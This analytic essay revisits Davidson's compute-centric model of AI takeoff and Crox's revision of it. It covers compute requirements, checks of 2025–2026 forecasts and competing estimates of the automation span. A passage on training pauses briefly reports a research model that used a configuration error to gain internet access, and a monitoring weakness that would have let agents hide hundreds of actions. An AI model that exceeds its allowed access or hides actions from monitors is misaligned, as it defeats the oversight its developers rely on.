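Crox's summary gives a date of about 2030, not late 2034 or late 2028. That date is the average of three scenarios he built by hand in spreadsheets, because the interactive model makes precise readings and small adjustments difficult.

| Scenario | Research tasks AI could automate in 2024 | OOMs from 1% to 100% | Growth of inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
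| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | No slowdown | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Modest slowdown | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Severe slowdown | 2035 |

The unweighted average of these dates is 2029.5. Crox meant the outer scenarios as stylised extremes, so the equal weights aren't estimates of how likely each scenario is. The conservative scenario alone makes the average about three years later.

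The spreadsheets also leave out the model's feedback loops. AI has no effect on research until roughly the final year, when Crox adds a speed-up by hand. He argues that AI contributes little before then. In the central scenario, he also slows the growth of physical compute from 4 times a year to 2.5 times by about 2030, because he doubts that companies would spend close to $1 trillion on data centres unless full automation looked very near.

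Crox argues that the central scenario doesn't need AI's help to get there by 2030. Without that help, he expects developers in 2029 to train a system with about 5e31 effective FLOP in data centres costing around $50 billion. He counts that as roughly enough, though it is a quarter of his own requirement, a gap that less than a year's growth would close. If software keeps improving threefold a year, the run would need about 2e28 physical FLOP, which Meta's planned Hyperion site could perform in nine months.

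Reaching 2e32 by late 2028 is harder. With ordinary software progress, a developer would need about 2e29 FLOP of physical compute, at least six times what Hyperion could do in nine months. AI would therefore have to add something like an extra OOM of software progress before the end of 2028.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. Those numbers alone give late 2034. The difference comes from Crox's judgement about what AI could do in late 2024, which Epoch AI didn't measure.

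### Where the systems of late 2026 fall on the original scale

A comparison with 2026 systems can test that judgement. No developer has published the training compute of its newest models, so estimates of their effective compute span a range. If the largest training run is still the size of Grok 4's and software has kept improving threefold a year, the best systems have about 6e29 effective FLOP, measured relative to 2020 algorithms. If effective compute has kept growing at the observed 10.7 times a year, they have about 3e30.

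Davidson's best guess for the 20% mark is 1e32, so the systems of late 2026 fall short by a factor of 30 to 180, or 1.5 to 2.3 OOMs.

This result depends on the base year. Epoch AI's interactive model uses the same numbers with 2022 algorithms, which makes them nine times more demanding and increases the shortfall to between 2.4 and 3.2 OOMs. The mismatch also affects Crox's revision. He replaced a figure that Davidson had stated in 2020 terms with one in 2022 terms, so almost one of the 3.7 OOMs he removed may come only from the change of base year.

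Each version of the scale also implies a share of all cognitive tasks that AI should be able to automate by now.

| Version of the scale | Share in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original schedule, 2020 algorithms | Under 5% |
| Original schedule, 2022 algorithms | None |
| Original requirement, 2020 algorithms, with 4 OOMs instead of 2 between 1% and 20% | 4% to 7% |
| Crox's requirement of 2e32, 2022 algorithms | About 30% to 40% |
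| Rough estimate from present evidence | 2% to 6% |

Crox's requirement implies far too much automation today. In his central scenario, AI can do about 30% of cognitive work in 2026, at least five times the rough estimate for the whole economy.

Part of the reason is that his 2.5% was a share of AI research tasks, but the 2e32 FLOP is a requirement for all cognitive tasks, and AI research is much further along in automation than the rest. Crox answers that this matters little, because AI that fully automated research would improve so fast that it could soon do everything else too. That may be true once research is fully automated, but it doesn't make the research share a good estimate of the share of all cognitive tasks in 2026.

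The shape of the schedule matters more. The code places only 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do 20%, and effective compute grows by that much in about two years. If the input is that AI could do a few per cent of tasks in late 2024, the output for late 2026 will therefore be near 20%, whatever happened in reality. Crox found the low end of the curve oddly steep and preferred a smoother one, but he kept the original shape so that readers could compare his results with Davidson's.

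A wider schedule changes the answer. If going from 1% to 20% of tasks took 4 OOMs, as many as going from 20% to 100%, the whole range would be 8 OOMs, the figure Crox used for his conservative scenario. In that scenario, AI could do 1% of tasks in late 2024, and full automation needs 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. That is equivalent to about 9e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, almost exactly Davidson's original requirement of 1e36. That requirement is therefore compatible with AI that did a little useful work in 2024 and somewhat more in 2026.

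The research figures can also be explained without lowering the requirement. According to Crox, AI in the interactive model reaches 20% of research tasks at about the time it reaches 6% of all tasks. The present estimates, 12% to 35% for research and 2% to 6% for all tasks, are roughly in that proportion. The original schedule puts the 6% mark at 5e30 FLOP, 1.5 to 9 times what the systems of late 2026 have. Longer thinking could plausibly cover that gap. On the 2022 version of the scale, the gap is 14 to 80 times, or 1.1 to 1.9 OOMs, still within the 1 to 3 OOMs that Davidson thought longer thinking might be worth.

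This evidence can't show that 1e36 FLOP is the right requirement. Performance on easy tasks is weak evidence of how much compute the hardest ones need, and any estimate based on it extrapolates over 5 to 8 orders of magnitude. In 2023, for instance, one early user of the model assumed that full automation needed only about 3e29 FLOP. The simulation had AI automating 4% of research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, close to Crox's estimate for 2024 and within the present range for 2026. But the best systems already have roughly 3e29 FLOP, and they can't do all cognitive work. The forecast looked accurate because the assumed requirement was too low and the assumed growth too slow, and these errors offset each other.

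What the requirement changes most is the date. Suppose effective compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year and AI gives no extra help:

| Requirement for full automation | 20% mark | 100% mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1e36, 2020 algorithms | 2028 | 2032 |
| 1e36, 2022 algorithms | 2029 | 2033 |
| 2e32, 2022 algorithms | Late 2025 | Mid-2029 |

These dates are optimistic for the higher requirement. At that pace, the run that reached 1e36 in 2032 would use nearly 3e30 FLOP of physical compute. Crox expected energy supply to become an obstacle to single runs at about 1e29, and money, chips and data at about 1e30. Developers would need much faster software progress to reach 1e36 by 2032, which is one reason the simulation with corrected growth and the original requirement takes until late 2034. They would reach the lower requirement at about the point where energy becomes an obstacle.

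### Crox's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Crox attached dated predictions to his central scenario, and enough time has passed to check several of them.

He expected AI to be able to automate at least 10% of research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20% by the end of 2026. The 2025 figure looks high. Anthropic rated Claude as leading less than 1% of the company's research as late as February 2026, although counting AI's part in shared tasks would give a higher figure. Crox had warned that 10% was probably an overestimate because the curve starts steeply. The 2026 figure is about as likely to be right as wrong, since the present range is 12% to 35%.

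He expected revenue at the leading companies to rise 3 to 10 times in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). That increase is near the bottom of his range and below the tenfold rise that he named as a sign of the aggressive scenario.

He predicted that in 2026 most of society would wake up to the prospect of AI that can do all cognitive work, investment would surge, public concern would grow and regulation would become closer. Investment has surged and public concern has reached heads of government, but formal regulation has lagged behind that concern. In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. The same month, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'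 AI development* that six American technology companies had agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

The prediction of mass layoffs directly attributed to AI in certain industries has fared worse. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Such a gap can open without layoffs if firms hire fewer beginners. Crox had said that he had no good sense of the scale of layoffs and that a public backlash might slow them greatly.

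His inputs, by contrast, need correcting upward. The central scenario had physical compute growing 3.25-fold a year between GPT-4 and the systems of 2025, while the compute used in the largest training run grew about fourfold a year. The conservative scenario allowed training runs to grow by three orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2035, and Grok 4 was already 1.4 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 by mid-2025. That scenario also assumed that each company would spend at most a few billion dollars a year on training hardware, but OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

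Only part of that money pays for training runs. A reader objected that data centres would cost more than Crox had assumed. Crox agreed, but noted that GPT-4.5 had cost about $400 million to train in a year when OpenAI spent some $7 billion on compute. If a single run takes only about 5% of the budget, his forecasts of training compute are easier to defend, but his claim that companies could afford that compute is weaker, because they also have to pay for the other 95%.

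The aggressive scenario has failed, because it predicted that AI would automate every task by the end of 2026. Averaging the other two scenarios by Crox's method moves his headline date from 2030 to about 2031. The central scenario predicts that AI will be able to automate half of all AI research by the end of 2027, which is its next test.

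## Do the observations favour a span of three years, a shorter one or a longer one?

The automation span equals the effective FLOP gap, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), divided by the OOMs that effective compute gains each year. Growth of 10.7 times a year is 1.03 OOMs. At that rate, developers would cross a 4-OOM gap in 3.9 years, even if AI gave them no help with research. The median gap in Davidson's simulations, 3.3 OOMs, would take 3.2 years.

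| Gap in OOMs | Years at 10.7 times a year | Years at half that speed | Years at 10.7 times a year, plus AI's help with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 3.3 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 15.5 | 4.6 |

Half speed means half as many OOMs a year, or growth of 3.3 times a year. Software gains of three times a year would provide almost that much even if training runs stopped growing. The last column assumes that AI makes software progress 2.5 times as fast, averaged over the whole crossing, while physical compute grows as before. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, AI's help shortened the crossing by the same factor.

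Three years is enough to cross a gap of 5.2 OOMs if AI's help raises the average speed to about 1.7 OOMs a year, 3.1 OOMs if AI doesn't help, and 1.5 OOMs at half the unaided speed. Measurements since 2023 have narrowed estimates of the speed to about 0.7 to 1 OOM a year. They have done much less to narrow estimates of the gap, which Davidson thought could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 OOMs. Most disagreement about the span is therefore about the size of the gap.

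Effective compute has grown much faster than the model assumed for 2023 to 2026, but Davidson expected a large acceleration later. Dividing the median gap in his simulations by the median span gives roughly 1.14 OOMs a year during the crossing, or about 14-fold growth a year. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expected more than 5-fold growth a year then and thought 100-fold possible. Developers have already reached roughly the speed he expected during the crossing, so the observed speed alone is no reason to shorten his three years.

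### The case for a shorter span

Crossing 4 OOMs in three years requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year. If physical compute stayed on its trend of about 3.6-fold growth a year, AI would have to make software progress about 1.6 times as fast, averaged over the crossing. METR's findings about Anthropic imply that AI has already sped up that company's progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and the effect should grow as AI takes over more tasks. For the crossing to take under three years, the rest of the industry would then need to do little more than catch up with Anthropic. But physical compute would also have to stay on trend, and limits on run length, power and chips could prevent that before 2030.

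A narrow gap would shorten the span more. Davidson's most vivid argument for a narrow gap compares people with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees optimised for human cognitive tasks perhaps still couldn't do 20% of them, yet the human brain has only about three times as many synapses. Training a model three times as large takes about ten times the compute, so the gap might be just 1 OOM, which developers would cross in a year. Like the IQ evidence, though, the comparison puts ability on a single scale, and AI's abilities in 2026 are very uneven.

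A lower training requirement also shortens the span. Davidson gave a 25% chance that the span would be under one year and a 50% chance that it would be under three. With a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, he would have raised these to 40% and 70%. Crox's rerun, with a requirement of 2e32 FLOP, gives a span of about two years.

Recent systems make the lowest requirements hard to defend, though. If full automation needs 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and the gap is 3 OOMs, AI should have been able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks at 1e28 FLOP. Grok 4 had more than ten times that in mid-2025, and AI can still do only about 2% to 6% of cognitive work. A requirement of 1e31 now fits the evidence only if the gap is about 1.2 OOMs or less. The best systems of late 2026 would then be 0.5 to 1.2 OOMs short of full automation, and developers would reach it between mid-2027 and early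 2028, so this case for a very short span can be checked by then.

The best evidence for a short span is that AI can do a larger share of AI research than of the rest of the economy. Davidson guessed that when AI could do 20% of all tasks, it would do at least 20% of research tasks and possibly 40%, which would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The middle estimates for late 2026 are 23% for research and about 4% for the economy, a larger gap than he expected. If AI could do half of research by the time it reached 20% of the economy, his formula would make research at least twice as fast.

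AI might automate research completely while much other work remains. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what would follow. They start from AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They keep the company's compute fixed, so all progress comes from software. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast (median 8). It then keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency, and they put the chance of this at about 60%.

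They estimate a 60% chance that such a company would make more than three years of AI progress in under a year, measured at recent rates of progress from software and compute combined. Three years at those rates is about 3 OOMs. If the rest of the economy were still 3 OOMs from full automation when AI had automated research, covering that distance would probably take less than a year. The estimate assumes that people never slow the work down to understand it or make it safe. It also gives no reason to expect AI to automate research sooner, since the simulation begins only when that is complete.

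The lead also implies a longer span. Research engineering has advantages that most other work lacks, such as results that a program can check. The larger the lead, the more likely the remaining tasks are much harder.

### The case for a longer span

Davidson's main reason to expect a wide gap is that AI may automate a fifth of all work by using strengths that don't help with the rest. AI does best on tasks that resemble its training or have plentiful data, where answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that brought nobody close to automating the rest. The first 20% of today's tasks could be automated in the same way.

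The evidence from 2026 fits this argument. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI is much better at research engineering than at reaching conclusions that experts accept. Time horizons also differ widely between fields. A gap of 6 orders of magnitude would take 5.8 years to cross at the present speed, or 3.4 years with substantial help from AI.

Davidson replied that firms find it hard to automate only part of a job, so AI that reached 20% would already be quite capable. He also found it hard to get a span of more than ten years from his model unless full automation needed at least 1e38 FLOP. But that result depends on the model's structure, which has no input for data and no way for investment to fall. If developers ran short of good data for the last tasks and investors then lost patience, the span could be long even with a modest compute requirement.

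Training runs might also stop growing. Software progress alone, at threefold gains a year, would then take 8.4 years to cross 4 orders of magnitude, and probably longer, because researchers need compute for experiments. If AI made software progress 2.5 times as fast, it would take 3.4 years. In early 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project guessed, with extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If that is right, progress can continue for a while without larger runs, since the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising steadily.

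Even a large error in the estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today would move Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by only about two years, provided his doubling time is right. Kokotajlo, of AI Futures Project, estimated in August 2026 that AI had doubled the speed of coding at AI companies. He expected the gain above normal speed to double every five months until coding was 20 times as fast, which he takes to be the level at which AI could replace the programmers. That would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and end in spring 2028. Starting from his lower bound for the current speed, 1.04 times normal, the same trend would take about 45 months and end in spring 2030. The doubling time is uncertain because it rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate their gains.

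Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* makes five separate arguments for later dates:

- Text written by AI would pollute the web and degrade training data, and copyright suits might remove some of the rest.
- More compute wouldn't give systems of that time common sense or abstract reasoning.
- Automation would raise GDP less than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for research.
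- A Chinese attack on Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would set AI back by about 20 months.
- Researchers working in parallel would duplicate more of each other's work than the model allows.

The arguments about data and money have held up poorly so far, since capabilities have kept rising and investors have funded research long before AI has changed GDP. Kannegieter thought AI needed a breakthrough or two in reasoning. Reasoning models were arguably one, but they arrived within a year or so, which counts against the argument's conclusion. An attack on Taiwan remains possible and would directly lengthen the span if it happened during that time.

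Kannegieter's argument about parallel work has the most bearing on the span. When he made the model's penalty for parallel research much heavier, its date for full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. Kokotajlo replied that the same change added only two years on aggressive settings and three on his own settings. He also questioned whether the penalty should apply, since researchers who work twice as fast because AI automates their coding are not doing more work in parallel. Another reader added that copies of an AI can share what they learn almost instantly, so they may behave more like one large researcher than many separate ones. Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. AI helps mainly by assisting people, as Kokotajlo imagined, but Anthropic also runs tens of thousands of agents at once, and they presumably repeat some of each other's work.

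Slow adoption doesn't lengthen the span as Davidson defines it, except indirectly, if disappointing sales led investors to cut spending.

Deliberate pauses in training would lengthen the span, and the model assumes none. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an incident on 20 September 2026, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted less than two weeks. In August, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning.

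Pauses this short hardly matter. A month without progress loses less than 0.1 OOM, and a pause before AI reaches 20% delays the start of the span without lengthening it. Rivals may also keep going, and the span depends on the best AI anywhere. But the reasons for pausing are likely to grow as agents do more of the research. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A year-long pause across the industry during the span would lengthen it by a year, and we can't estimate how likely that is from the 2023 to 2026 data.

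### The case for about three years

Davidson's three-year estimate could still be right because his errors offset each other. He assumed too little growth before the crossing and expected a surge in spending during it, but much of that surge has already happened. If the growth of physical compute halves, to 1.9 times a year, while AI makes software progress 1.6 times as fast, effective compute would still grow 10.7 times a year and a gap of 3.3 OOMs would take just over three years to cross. A wide gap could also offset AI's help, since crossing 6 OOMs with substantial help would take 3.4 years.

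Errors in the size of the gap and in how much AI speeds up research can add up instead of cancelling, because both depend on how uneven AI's abilities are. If its abilities are very uneven, the gap is wide and people remain a bottleneck in research, so developers might need almost six years to cross 6 OOMs. If its abilities are fairly even, the gap is narrow and research speeds up quickly, so crossing 2 OOMs could take about one year. Three years is a reasonable middle of the range, but if the actual span is within a few months of that, it would be partly luck.

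The evidence of 2026 favours a longer span over a shorter one. The evidence that AI abilities are uneven is clearer than the evidence that AI greatly speeds up research. The easiest ways to speed up a takeoff, spending more money and using a larger share of the world's chips, will also be harder to use later. A central estimate of three to four years for the whole economy fits this evidence better than one of two years.

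### How later models define the span

Later forecasts often give shorter or longer "takeoffs" because they measure something else. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) measures from the "Automated Coder", AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. Between these points, AI becomes able to do all AI research and then as good as top experts at nearly everything, which is already somewhat beyond Davidson's endpoint. The forecast therefore omits most of his span and includes progress that comes after it.

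In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this period was about one year, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was about two. They disagreed more about when it would start. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons had been doubling about every four months, faster than either had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

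By August the forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. AI Futures Project now had three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and they gave similar dates. It also compared events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and reaches superintelligence within a year, and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The model now included the time developers need to train a new system before they benefit from better methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts assume that everyone goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no pauses.

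These dates imply a span for AI research if we assume that AI passed 20% of research tasks in mid-2026. Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder is mid-2028, two years later, and in December 2025 he expected full automation of research about a year after the coder, so his span is about three years. Lifland's coder arrives after four years and superintelligence after about six, so his span for research is between four and six years. Kokotajlo's span is therefore shorter than Davidson's median of five years, and Lifland's is about the same.

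METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to a longer span. Thomas Kwa made this model deliberately conservative and gave it 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. AI's share of research follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. Automation multiplies people's labour only by the minimum in Davidson's formula, because Kwa assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. He also assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026, and his median date for 99% is about six and a half years later, in the second half of 2032. On that assumption AI passed 20% before January 2026, so the span from 20% to 99% is longer still.

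Kwa doesn't state an effective FLOP gap, but his assumptions imply one. He assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 for AI's share to rise from 50% to 73%. On his S-curve, going from 20% to 99% then takes 4 to 11 OOMs, with a midpoint of about 7.4, far above Davidson's 4. Most of the difference comes from the end of the curve, where going from 90% to 99% takes 3 OOMs at that midpoint. Ending at 90% instead would shorten the span by several years. The result also depends on the starting share, which is higher than the 12% to 35% that seems reasonable for late 2026.

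| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, whole economy | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% | 3 years |
| Davidson, AI research | 20% of research tasks | 100% | 5 years |
| METR | 25% to 50% of AI research, January 2026 | 99% | About 6.5 years |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | AI that replaces all coders | Superintelligence | 1 year (Kokotajlo), 2 years (Lifland) |
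| Davidson and Houlden | 100% of AI research | No fixed end | 60% chance of 3 years' progress in under a year |

### Why the date is easier to estimate than the span

The forecasts agree much more closely on when full automation might arrive. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model with updated data gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE gives 2034. Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

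Effective compute is already about six years ahead of the slower version of the model's path, so full automation should come years earlier whatever happens next. But the extra growth came before AI could automate 20% of the economy, so it doesn't shorten the gap between 20% and 100%.

The date is still uncertain because it depends on a training requirement that nobody can measure. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from 2027 to 2085. The forecasts also share much of their evidence, including METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's compute figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The observations have nevertheless moved the date by several years, while hardly changing the range of plausible gaps. Everything observed before AI reaches 20% could be the same whether the hardest tasks are then 2 OOMs away or 8.

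### Whether the clock has already started

The span has almost certainly not begun for the whole economy, but it may well have begun for AI research, depending on how one counts AI work that people supervise.

This choice changes the span even if the events stay the same. Suppose AI can do all AI research by the end of 2031. If supervised work counts and the span began in mid-2026, it lasts five and a half years. If only unsupervised work counts and AI reaches 20% in mid-2028, it lasts three and a half years.

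An early start also makes a short span for research easier to test. If the span began at the start of 2026, a length under three years would require AI to automate all AI research by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of that at just under 30%, up from about 15% before a run of impressive results in software engineering. In 2023, Davidson also gave about 30% to a span under three years for AI research. The match may be a coincidence, but even a forecaster who has recently come to expect much faster progress doesn't expect research to take less time than Davidson did.

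The length of the crossing also depends on when it starts, and a later start would make AI's ability to speed up research matter more. Developers who began a 4-OOM crossing in late 2026 could finish by late 2030 at the present pace, about when the largest run's share of chips might reach its ceiling. If the crossing began in 2029, most of it would happen after growth in physical compute had slowed, perhaps to the 0.4 OOMs a year that chip sales alone would support. It would take about 4.6 years without AI's help, but only 2.5 years if AI made software progress 2.5 times as fast.
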